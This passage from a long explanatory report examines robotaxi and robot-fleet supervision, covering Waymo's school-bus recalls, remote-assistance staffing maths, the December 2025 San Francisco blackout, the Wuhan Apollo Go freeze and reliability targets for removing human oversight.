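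The five violations show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but they do not prove that the fix failed, because the rollout was still under way for most of that period and some cars were running the old version. The district was asking for the third kind of solution, keeping the cars away from school buses. Waymo declined, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

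NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall (Topka's 2025 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. Waymo owned all 3,067 recalled vehicles and had already updated them, so the recall was in effect a formal record of a finished repair. Waymo believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

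The violations continued. In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. By late January the district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026). Another occurred on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

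Even so, the update probably helped. The district had been recording about 1.5 violations a week before 20 November. It recorded four more by late January, over perhaps six weeks of school excluding holidays, which is less than half the earlier rate. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with a fix that removed one cause and left others. Waymo's count also suggests more than one cause. The company linked only 12 citations to the behaviour in the recall, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. Some of the other violations may not have led to a citation, but this fix would not have prevented any that had a different cause.

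At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January the software stopped for the bus and asked for help, as the second kind of solution requires, and the car passed the bus only because the remote agent gave the wrong answer.

A better driving model would not have corrected that answer. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, or have the car wait until the bus leaves, which seldom takes more than a minute or two. The NTSB is examining the January incident and the others in Austin in investigation HWY26FH007. It has established what the agent answered but not yet the probable cause. Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem, and expected the final report to take one to two years.

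In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). "Most" is hard to interpret without the numbers, because the periods before and after the fix differ in length. About eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout, and about 50 more passed before the new inquiry. If 51% of the incidents fell in the later period, the weekly rate dropped by more than 80%, but if 90% did, it rose by more than 40%. The public cannot see the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

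Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That period includes the first two to three months of the new school year. In the same months a year earlier, the Austin district recorded more than one violation a week. The period also includes the summer holiday, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a witness catches it. Even so, this is the best public evidence that Waymo's later work has made the problem much rarer. The November 2025 update can't be called a solution, because violations continued for at least four months after it.

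Waymo's managers have claimed less than a "fix". Vishay Nihalani, a product director, told ABC News that the company's changes made such situations "much less likely" and that people should not expect perfection, according to Good Morning America. That reasonably describes what retraining and new rules can do, but without a number, no one can judge whether "much less likely" is enough.

### How old cases come back

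The August 2025 update shows how new software can make a car fail in a case it used to handle. Waymo's cars had driven with the priority-vehicle feature before then without showing this behaviour, so a test on the previous version would have found nothing wrong. The company has to repeat its old tests on every release and run them long enough to catch delayed failures. A simulation that ended when the car stopped for the bus would have missed it setting off again ten seconds later.

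An edge case solved in one place can also reopen in another. School buses differ in their lights and signs, and after the Austin violations Waymo worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. A car trained to recognise one city's buses may recognise another's less reliably. The Good–Turing estimate also becomes much less useful when a company expands. If only 2% of the interventions logged in Phoenix are of new types, that figure applies to more driving in Phoenix, not to a first winter in a northern city.

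Seasons gradually change which edge cases a self-driving fleet encounters. School buses disappear in June and return in August, and by then the fleet may be running software that has been tested around them only in simulation. Flooding, snow and low winter sun are also seasonal. A company that fixes a snow problem in March may have to wait until December to find out whether the fix worked.

Roadworks pose several of these difficulties at once, because they can appear anywhere and look different each time. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Five months later, it recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale,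 2026) counts 11 such entries and reports that the cars are staying off freeways until Waymo has a final remedy. The June repair may have been too narrow, or the cars may have met closures that looked different. Either way, a problem that engineers had already worked on returned in a slightly different form, and Waymo again had to keep its cars away from it.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the second recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo's cars had also stopped for school buses and then moved off, and had slowed for standing water and then driven into it. These failures may share a weakness in how the software determines when it is safe to proceed, or they may be unrelated. A company that files them under "police", "buses" and "floods" could fix each one separately and miss a common cause.

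## How the number of devices per person is calculated

When devices request help less often, the number of staff needed falls by a smaller proportion than the number of requests, because requests come at irregular times and a company needs spare people for busy moments. If one event makes hundreds of devices request help at once, the company can need as many people for that evening as it did before the devices improved.

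### Fan-out

The simplest estimate is fan-out, which the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed in the early 2000s to describe how many robots one person can run:

fan-out = (time a device works alone ÷ time one intervention takes) + 1

Suppose a device works alone for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help. While the supervisor helps it, 59 others can be working, so the fan-out is 59 ÷ 1 + 1 = 60. The intervention time must include the time the supervisor takes to understand the scene. If that adds 30 seconds, the fan-out drops to about 40.

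A supervisor could cover 60 devices that each need one minute of help an hour if the requests were spaced exactly a minute apart. In practice, requests arrive unevenly. They average one a minute, but if they are independent, about 37% of minutes have no request and about 26% have two or more. The supervisor can't use idle minutes to handle requests that haven't arrived yet, so some devices have to wait.

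Fan-out is therefore an upper limit, which a company reaches only if its supervisors are busy every minute of the shift. The company has to stay further below this limit if it wants fewer requests to arrive when every supervisor is busy. If it allows this for only 1% of requests, one person working alone can't cover even two of these devices, because when one requests help, there is a 1 in 60 chance (1.7%) that the supervisor is already helping the other.

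### Offered load and the Erlang B formula

Telephone companies had the same problem with lines and callers, and the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published a solution in 1917. It starts from the offered load, the average number of supervisors that requests keep busy:

offered load = help requests per hour × hours each one takes

A fleet of 3,000 devices that each ask once an hour, for one minute, has an offered load of 3,000 × 1/60 = 50. The Erlang B formula then gives the chance that a request finds every supervisor busy:

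P = (Aᵏ ÷ k!) ÷ (1 + A + A² ÷ 2! + … + Aᵏ ÷ k!)

*A* is the offered load, *k* is the number of supervisors on duty, and *k*! means 1 × 2 × 3 × … × *k*. Each term in the second bracket is the relative likelihood that a particular number of supervisors is busy, starting with none. The formula divides the last term, for all *k* being busy, by the sum of all the terms. It holds for any mix of short and long answers with the same average length, but only if devices request help independently of one another.

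With 50 supervisors for a load of 50, about 10% of requests would arrive when no supervisor was free. With 63 supervisors the share is just over 1%, and with 64 it is 0.8%. A company that wants to keep this share below 1% therefore needs 64 supervisors, who cover 47 devices each instead of the 60 calculated from fan-out. The table applies the same target to other fleets.

| Devices | Requests per device | Offered load | Supervisors needed | Devices per supervisor |
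|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | One an hour | 50 | 64 | 47 |
| 3,000 | One every ten hours | 5 | 11 | 273 |
| 300 | One an hour | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| 300 | One every ten hours | 0.5 | 4 | 75 |

When requests from the large fleet fall tenfold, its staff falls only about sixfold, from 64 to 11. The same improvement reduces the small fleet's staff by an even smaller factor, from 11 to 4. Random variation is proportionally larger when the load is small, so a small team needs relatively more spare people. The team of 64 has 14 more people than its average load requires, or 28% extra, while the team of 11 has more than twice as many as its average load requires.

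The fleets in the first and third rows use the same devices, which make requests at the same rate, but the larger fleet has 47 devices per supervisor and the smaller one has 27. A company can therefore report more devices per supervisor just because it has bought more devices. Outsiders would need to know the rate of requests to tell whether the devices have improved or the fleet has only grown.

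In the team of 11, each person is busy only 45% of the time. If a manager cut three people because they seemed unnecessary, nobody would be free when about 7% of requests arrived, over eight times as many as with the full team.

The offered load is the rate of requests multiplied by the time each answer takes, so halving either one reduces the load by the same amount. If the 3,000 devices still each sent a request once an hour but each answer took 30 seconds, the load would be 25 and the company would need 36 people. Improving the supervisor's screen is a good way to shorten answers, but hurrying the supervisor is risky because they may approve something without looking properly.

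These figures count only people at their desks. May Mobility gives its remote staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. With those breaks, a company would need 73 people on shift to keep 64 desks occupied. It would also have to repeat the calculation for the busiest hour, since a team sized for the daily average would be too small in the evening rush.

Erlang B treats a request as lost if no supervisor is free. This suits devices that need help immediately or not at all, but most help requests can wait. A related formula, Erlang C, covers requests that join a queue. With 64 supervisors and a load of 50, about 4% of requests would wait, for about four seconds on average. In ordinary conditions, a team that meets the 1% target therefore gives very good service to devices that can wait.

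### Turning a success rate into requests

Makers of picking arms usually quote a success rate per pick, but staffing depends on failures per hour, which also depend on the pace of work. An arm that succeeds in 99.9% of its picks and makes 1,000 picks an hour fails once an hour. If every failure stops the arm until a person helps, and the help takes a minute, the arm needs as much supervision as each device in the first row of the table. At 99%, it would stop ten times an hour, and a person could cover only six arms even by the generous fan-out estimate. A home robot with a 99.9% success rate that did ten chores a day would need help about once every 100 days.

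The success rate can be misleading in either direction. An arm may recover from a failed grip by trying again, without sending a request to the supervisor. Undetected failures, such as picking up two items at once, take none of the supervisor's time.

For cars, the equivalent step is to convert a rate per mile into a rate per hour. Cars run by Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, needed a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco, according to a press report that Hickert and colleagues cite in the study below. At an average of 12 mph, each car would have made between two and five requests an hour. If each request had taken a minute, a fleet of 3,000 such cars would have had an offered load of 120 to 240, several times the load in the example.

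### Supervising only the merges

*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) estimates how many remote supervisors it would take to watch self-driving cars merge on motorways. Hickert, Li and Wu had earlier analysed the same question with queueing theory alone. For the 2024 study, the researchers used sensor counts to simulate the traffic of Wednesday 1 August 2018, second by second, at 1,097 merge points in three southern California counties.

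A self-driving car got a supervisor only when it and a vehicle in the lane it was joining could both reach the merge point within five seconds. The researchers counted how many cars needed a supervisor at each moment, then compared the day's peak with the peak number of self-driving cars on the motorways. The second peak is the number of supervisors needed if every car has its own.

| County | Share of vehicles that drive themselves | Peak with one supervisor per vehicle | Peak with supervised merges only | Vehicles per supervisor |
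|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 25% | 3,406 | 24 | 142 |
| San Bernardino | 25% | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Los Angeles | 25% | 5,067 | 32 | 158 |
| Los Angeles | 75% | 15,329 | 67 | 229 |

The number of supervisors fell by more than 99% in every case. In Los Angeles County, three times as many self-driving cars needed only about twice as many supervisors, the same advantage of size as in the Erlang table. At the 25% share, the county needed 32 supervisors at its peak, four times the average of eight who were busy.

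Hickert and colleagues also tested cars that share where they are going with each other and change lanes to let others in. When 75% of cars were of this kind, Los Angeles needed 38 supervisors at the peak instead of 67. Across all the scenarios, cooperation reduced the share of merges that would go unsupervised by an average of nearly four orders of magnitude.

Most of the 99% saving comes from not supervising the cars for the rest of the trip, so it depends on the cars needing no help with roadworks, debris or lane changes elsewhere. The study also assumes that supervisors move from one merge to the next without a pause, and leaves breaks and the time between tasks to later research. Five seconds may be too short for a supervisor who has just switched from another car. The low-prevalence effect would also be a problem, since nearly every merge is uneventful.

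### One large team or several small ones

Pooling means letting one team serve several fleets or regions, which reduces the total staff needed. Suppose three cities each have an offered load of 5, and the target is 1%. By Erlang's formula, separate teams need 11 people each, or 33 in all, while a single team with the combined load of 15 needs 24. The single team can be smaller because the three cities are unlikely to all be busy at the same time.

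Pooling reduces the number of people needed by more when the target is stricter. If someone must be free for at least 99.9% of requests when they arrive, the separate teams need 42 people and the single team needs 28, so pooling saves 14 people instead of nine. Hickert and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined the supervisors of their three counties.

Pooling has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Supervisors have to know the road rules and signs of every place they cover. The large team also has less spare capacity relative to its workload, so it handles a rise in requests everywhere less well. If requests increase by 20%, the share of requests that arrive when no supervisor is free rises from 0.8% to about 2% for the team of 11, but to 6% for the team of 64.

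### Giving one person several requests

A company short of supervisors might let each of them handle several requests at once. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested this with 23 people who had no experience of remote assistance. Between one and four simulated cars approached motorway roadworks that they could not get through without help. All the requests arrived together, and each participant had 120 seconds to guide every car through.

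Each participant guided a car in three ways. They drew its path with the mouse, placed a series of points for it to follow, or chose from paths that the software suggested. They could steer one car at a time while watching a second.

With more requests, participants missed more of them and left cars waiting for longer. They rated their workload at 5.5 out of 20 with one request and 9.5 with four. Drawing paths was the worst method, especially with four cars, while choosing a suggested path gave the fewest misses and the lowest workload. This fits the offered load calculation, since people finish sooner when they only have to choose a path. But the suggestions in the experiment always included at least one good path, and a real car that could plan a good path would often not need help.

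Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be suitable. Their experiment only weakly supports a particular number, because a participant with four cars also had only a quarter of the time for each, so some of the extra misses could come from the shorter time rather than the effort of switching. The participants were also young and rested, worked for about 80 minutes, and had no delay on the video link. A tired supervisor on a real network would probably manage fewer requests.

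A supervisor can help one car while another is following its path. If two cars request help at the same time, one has to wait.

### The San Francisco blackout

All these calculations treat requests as independent, meaning that when one car needs help, other cars are no more likely to need it. This assumption failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city and traffic lights went dark across a large area.

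Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that confirmation requests spiked and agents fell behind.

Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars met the first dark traffic signals at about noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back.

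Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. Waymo says that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says somebody had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

The 96% figure doesn't show how long the cars stood still. It would include a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove off. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

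The city's transport agency described the consequences in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026):

- At 2:20 p.m., the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it so that other crews could get in.
- At 5:14 p.m., an ambulance set out for an address near 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
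- At 5:43 p.m., a dispatcher asked Waymo to remove a car that was blocking a fire engine's route to a working fire. The dispatcher was still on hold ten minutes later.

Stalled cars also blocked public transport vehicles at least seven times, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks the true number was much higher, because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports. It also acknowledges that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from the blackout's.

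The shortage of people extended beyond the agents who advise cars. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, most of it on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). During another emergency six months earlier, in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

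Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful but a little too simple, because the software controlled when the cars requested help and where they waited, while the company chose how many people would be available to respond.

### Why the delays came on suddenly

Answers to Waymo's cars became slow only after about five hours, which is typical of a queue. In the earlier example of 64 supervisors with a load of 50, few requests wait, and the waits last seconds. At a load of 60, about half of the requests wait, but only for 15 seconds on average. At 63, the average wait is a minute. Above 64, requests arrive faster than people can answer them, and the queue grows until devices stop sending requests.

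Stalled cars can create more work because they block other cars, which may then need help too, and because agents take longer to understand a crowded junction. Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could compound delays well beyond what the shortage of people alone would cause. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first.

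A surge in requests can leave most of a fleet waiting, as a rough model shows. Suppose 800 cars normally request help once an hour, for a minute each time. Their offered load is about 13, so a company with a 1% target has 22 supervisors for them. Then a blackout makes every car request help again after ten minutes of driving. The 22 supervisors can answer 22 requests a minute, and each car drives for ten minutes after getting help, so at most 220 cars are moving at any time. Another 22 are getting help, and the remaining 558 wait about 25 minutes each.

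| Change to the model | Supervisors | Cars waiting at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | About 560 |
| Twice as many supervisors | 44 | About 320 |
| Half the cars leave the road | 22 | About 160 |
| Cars ask every 40 minutes instead of every ten | 22 | A handful |
| Normal requests were ten times rarer, so the company has fewer staff | 5 | About 745 |

The real blackout was much milder than this, since Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops over 11 hours. The last row still matters for any company whose devices are improving. If each car normally requests help only once every ten hours, five supervisors are enough for all 800 on an ordinary day. But if the cars still request help at every dark signal, the more reliable fleet will do worse in a blackout, because the company has dismissed most of the supervisors who would have answered. A company can safely cut supervisors as requests become rarer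 only if requests during a crisis become rarer too.

### Which remedies would help

Waymo has focused on reducing how many requests its cars send to remote assistance. It says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. A Waymo product director explains in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at a dark traffic signal.

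In the model, this change is by far the most effective, and it requires no extra staff. Its safety depends on how often the agents' answers corrected the car. The requests achieved little if agents nearly always confirmed what the car already intended, but if they stopped even a few cars from driving into a junction at the wrong moment, some of those mistakes will now go undetected. Waymo has the records that would settle this but hasn't published them. The change also only addresses dark signals, so it wouldn't help after an earthquake that left the lights working but the roads full of rubble.

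Triage means answering the most urgent requests first instead of the oldest. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created such a system. Triage can't shorten the queue, but it can greatly reduce the harm caused by waiting, since a car in front of an ambulance matters far more than one beside an empty kerb. However, it is hard to identify the urgent cars. The dispatchers knew where the ambulance was, but they were on hold, so sorting the cars' requests better would have done little good without a faster hotline. Waymo says it has also given its hotline staff more training.

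Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's governing board, called for a workforce that can expand in emergencies, according to The Voice of San Francisco. In the model, doubling the staff still leaves 320 cars waiting, and a company would need more than 70 supervisors instead of 22 to keep up. Nobody will pay for that many people to sit idle all year. They would also have to be trained and certified, and able to reach a desk within minutes. The best argument for pooling is that a shared national team can move people from quiet cities to the one in trouble, but this fails if several cities are in trouble at once. Reserve staff make more sense for the hotline and for field crews, where a few extra people could have made a large difference.

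Taking vehicles off the road stops them from sending requests. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began to have problems. Waymo told the hearing that it let trips continue at first because its rule was to get riders to their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when electricity would return had been too optimistic. An automatic alert now tells Waymo when requests about dead signals suddenly rise, which should help it act sooner.

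Suspending a service doesn't clear the streets immediately. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Cars returning to a depot still have to cross dark junctions, and Waymo's facilities had also lost power. Telling cars to park at the nearest safe kerb would be faster than recalling them, and parked cars wouldn't need to send questions to remote staff.

Another option is to change where a car waits. A Waymo car that loses its connection looks for a suitable place to pull over. In the blackout, the connection worked but answers were slow, and cars stayed at the junction. A company could treat an unanswered request like a lost connection after, say, 30 seconds. Some cars would have nowhere to pull over, but each one that reached a kerb would delay its passenger instead of blocking the road.

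San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. It also wants data on the number, length and location of stops. That seems reasonable, because a company can calculate its ordinary staffing from its own records, but the city knows more about which roads its ambulances will need.

### Other fleet stoppages in 2026

Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco traffic again on 4 July 2026, when dozens of them got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, so the scarce resource this time was the field crew. Marking a blackout region could not have helped, since the signals weren't the problem. Lurie then asked the state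 for new standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

In November Waymo withdrew cars earlier. It tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes two stalled cars, one of which blocked traffic at a flooded junction. That is far fewer than the dozens that stalled during the substation fire. The events are too different for a strict comparison, partly because storms, unlike substation fires, can be forecast, but the result is what one would expect from taking cars off the road in time.

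The most serious comparable case was in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when over a hundred robotaxis from Apollo Go, the service of the technology company Baidu, froze. Some stopped on elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the cars did not pull over, and that some stood in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. According to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, police reported no injuries, though online videos showed other vehicles running into the backs of stopped cars.

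One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent who blamed a network fault, and got out. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats this account and reports that Apollo Go resumed service in outlying parts of Wuhan in August. By early September, Baidu had not published the cause or what it had changed.

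Police called the Wuhan incident a system failure. A commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safe stop on the spot. If that is right, the failure differed from the one in San Francisco, where the cars sent more requests for help than people could answer. More remote supervisors would not have helped in Wuhan, because they could not have reached a car with no connection.

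Recovery time still depended on the number of people. If ten field crews each need half an hour per car, they take five hours to clear a hundred cars, no matter how rarely the cars normally fail. Erlang's formula doesn't apply here, because it is based on failures spread over time, and a shared network, map or software version can make a whole fleet fail at once.

China restored robotaxi authorisations in July after suspending them for several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). A draft national safety standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. If cars could reliably get out of the way without help, a company could staff its remote team for an ordinary evening, because on busier evenings the extra cars could wait at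 the kerb until an operator was free. If cars stop in the middle lane instead, the company needs enough operators for bad evenings too.

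## What reliability is needed before the person can be removed

Whether a device can work unwatched depends on the failures it doesn't detect and how much harm they do. Having enough staff to answer every help request may not be sufficient, because a device won't request help for a failure it hasn't detected. A robot vacuum can clean alone even if it gets stuck every week, but an airliner whose flight controls failed once a year would be too dangerous to fly.

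### How harm sets the target

For any one type of situation, a rough estimate is:

serious harm per mile = situations per mile × chance of an error × chance that the error badly hurts someone

A supervisor would reduce the total by catching some of the errors. Once the supervisor has gone, the miss rate is 100%.

Suppose a robotaxi company accepts one dangerous error per million miles in each type of situation. If its cars pass two traffic lights per mile, they can misread only one light in two million. If they meet a fallen power line once every 100,000 miles, they can mishandle one in ten. The cars can therefore be much worse at rare situations than at common ones. But there are many kinds of rare situation, and a thousand kinds with the same allowance would add up to one dangerous error per 1,000 miles.

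A system that can stop safely needs less reliability elsewhere. If a car fails once every 10,000 miles but recognises 99% of its failures and pulls over safely, it fails dangerously once every million miles. An airliner can't do this, because it has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. A robotaxi can stop, but not always in a safe place, as when cars froze in the middle lanes of Wuhan's ring roads.

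| Device | Worst likely result of an error | Safe stop | Rough target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | A broken vase | Almost anywhere | Gets stuck less than once a week, for convenience |
| Warehouse arm behind a fence | Damaged goods, or a crushed worker if the gate switch fails | Yes, by cutting the power | A bad pick every hour may be tolerable, but the gate switch should fail dangerously less than once per million hours |
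| Robotaxi | Several deaths | Often, but not in a fast lane | Fewer deaths than human drivers cause, which is about one per 3.7 million hours |
| Airliner | Hundreds of deaths | None in the air | Less than one failure per billion flight hours, for each type of failure that could destroy the aircraft |

The robotaxi figure takes the US death rate of 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and assumes an average speed of 25 mph.

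The warehouse arm has two reliability targets, a loose one for its picking software and a strict one for the switch that cuts the power when somebody opens the gate in the fence. The software can be fairly unreliable because the switch protects people. Without the fence, the software would have to recognise people and keep the arm away from them, so it would have to meet the strict target. A company can sometimes remove the human supervisor sooner by adding a simple barrier than by improving the AI.

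### Industrial and aviation targets

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from machinery. It sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that work continuously or are used often, each level covers a range of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
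| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

A million hours is about 114 years, so even SIL 1, which allows up to ten dangerous failures per million hours, limits a single machine to about one every 11 years.

For functions that seldom operate, such as an emergency valve, the standard limits the chance of failure each time the function is needed. Engineers can work out that limit from how often the need arises and how often they can tolerate the accident, according to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* If a tank would overflow once in ten years without the valve, and the owner will tolerate one overflow in 1,000 years, the valve may fail one time in 100.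 The same calculation applies to the fallen power line above.

Aviation regulators based their limit of one failure per billion flight hours on past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in their systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one accident caused by system faults per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, so they allowed each to occur at most once per billion hours.

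Engineers reach such low rates mainly through duplication. If two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But two copies of a neural network will make the same mistake when given the same confusing image. Networks trained separately may also fail on the same images, in which case multiplying their failure rates would make the pair look far safer than it is.

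The SIL bands suit parts that wear out at a known rate. For software, which doesn't wear out, IEC 61508 mostly prescribes how carefully engineers must specify, write and test the code at each level. That works less well for a neural network, because it has no line of code defining a pedestrian that a reviewer could check. Its failure rate also depends on what it encounters, so the same network might fail once in a million hours on quiet streets but once in a thousand hours near a fairground.

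Koopman and Widen (2024) add in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry standards focus on hazards engineers have identified in advance and assume that a human supervises the vehicle. A driverless car has no supervisor and must still handle hazards that engineers did not identify. The bands remain useful for a gate switch or a brake circuit, but they cannot be used to certify the software that decides whether to brake.

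### The rule of three

A device that has never failed may still fail tomorrow, so a clean record gives only an upper limit on its failure rate. If each use has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* uses without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* uses without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below:

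3 ÷ n

A robot arm that makes 3,000 picks without dropping anything probably drops fewer than one item in 1,000. If it drops one item in *n* picks, the upper limit on its drop rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and if it drops two, to about 6.3 ÷ *n*. These estimates assume that failures are independent, that somebody notices every one, and that future work resembles the test.

Testing can show whether a system meets the easier targets. If a vacuum completed 300 runs without getting stuck, that would show it gets stuck less than once in 100 runs, and ten households could do those runs in a month. To show that a gate switch fails less than once per million hours, a manufacturer needs three million hours without a failure, or about four months of running 1,000 switches. The aviation target would take three billion hours. Even 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years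 to reach that total, so regulators have to rely on analysis of the design.

### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died in US road crashes, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. They asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher:

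(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 ÷ 1.09 is 2.75. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

That distance would show only that the cars are no worse than people. If they were 20% safer, a company would need to drive them about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. If they were 5% safer, it would need 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

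*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters most when the cars are much safer than people. For cars with 80% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, which cannot be enough, because 275 million are required even with no deaths. The 11 billion mile estimate is little affected, because the cars would have about 100 deaths over that distance. The 275 million figure is unaffected, because it does not use the normal distribution.

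The death rate for human drivers also varies. By around 2022 it was one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom, according to figures that Koopman and Widen cite in another paper. Multiplying these distances by three gives 222 million miles without a death for an American fleet and 576 million for a British one.

Fleets are now much larger than the hundred cars assumed in the 2016 calculation. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. But it drives those miles with no one at the wheel, so the evidence comes after the decision to remove the driver, which it was meant to justify. Miles with a safety driver come earlier but are harder to interpret, because the driver prevents some crashes and engineers have to estimate what the car would have done alone.

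### Waymo's crash record

In February 2026, Waymo's published comparison covered 127 million driverless miles and showed 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports that those miles ran to September 2025. Waymo has since extended the record to June 2026.

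| Driving up to | Driverless miles | Fewer crashes with a serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 127 million | 90% |
| December 2025 | 171 million | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% |

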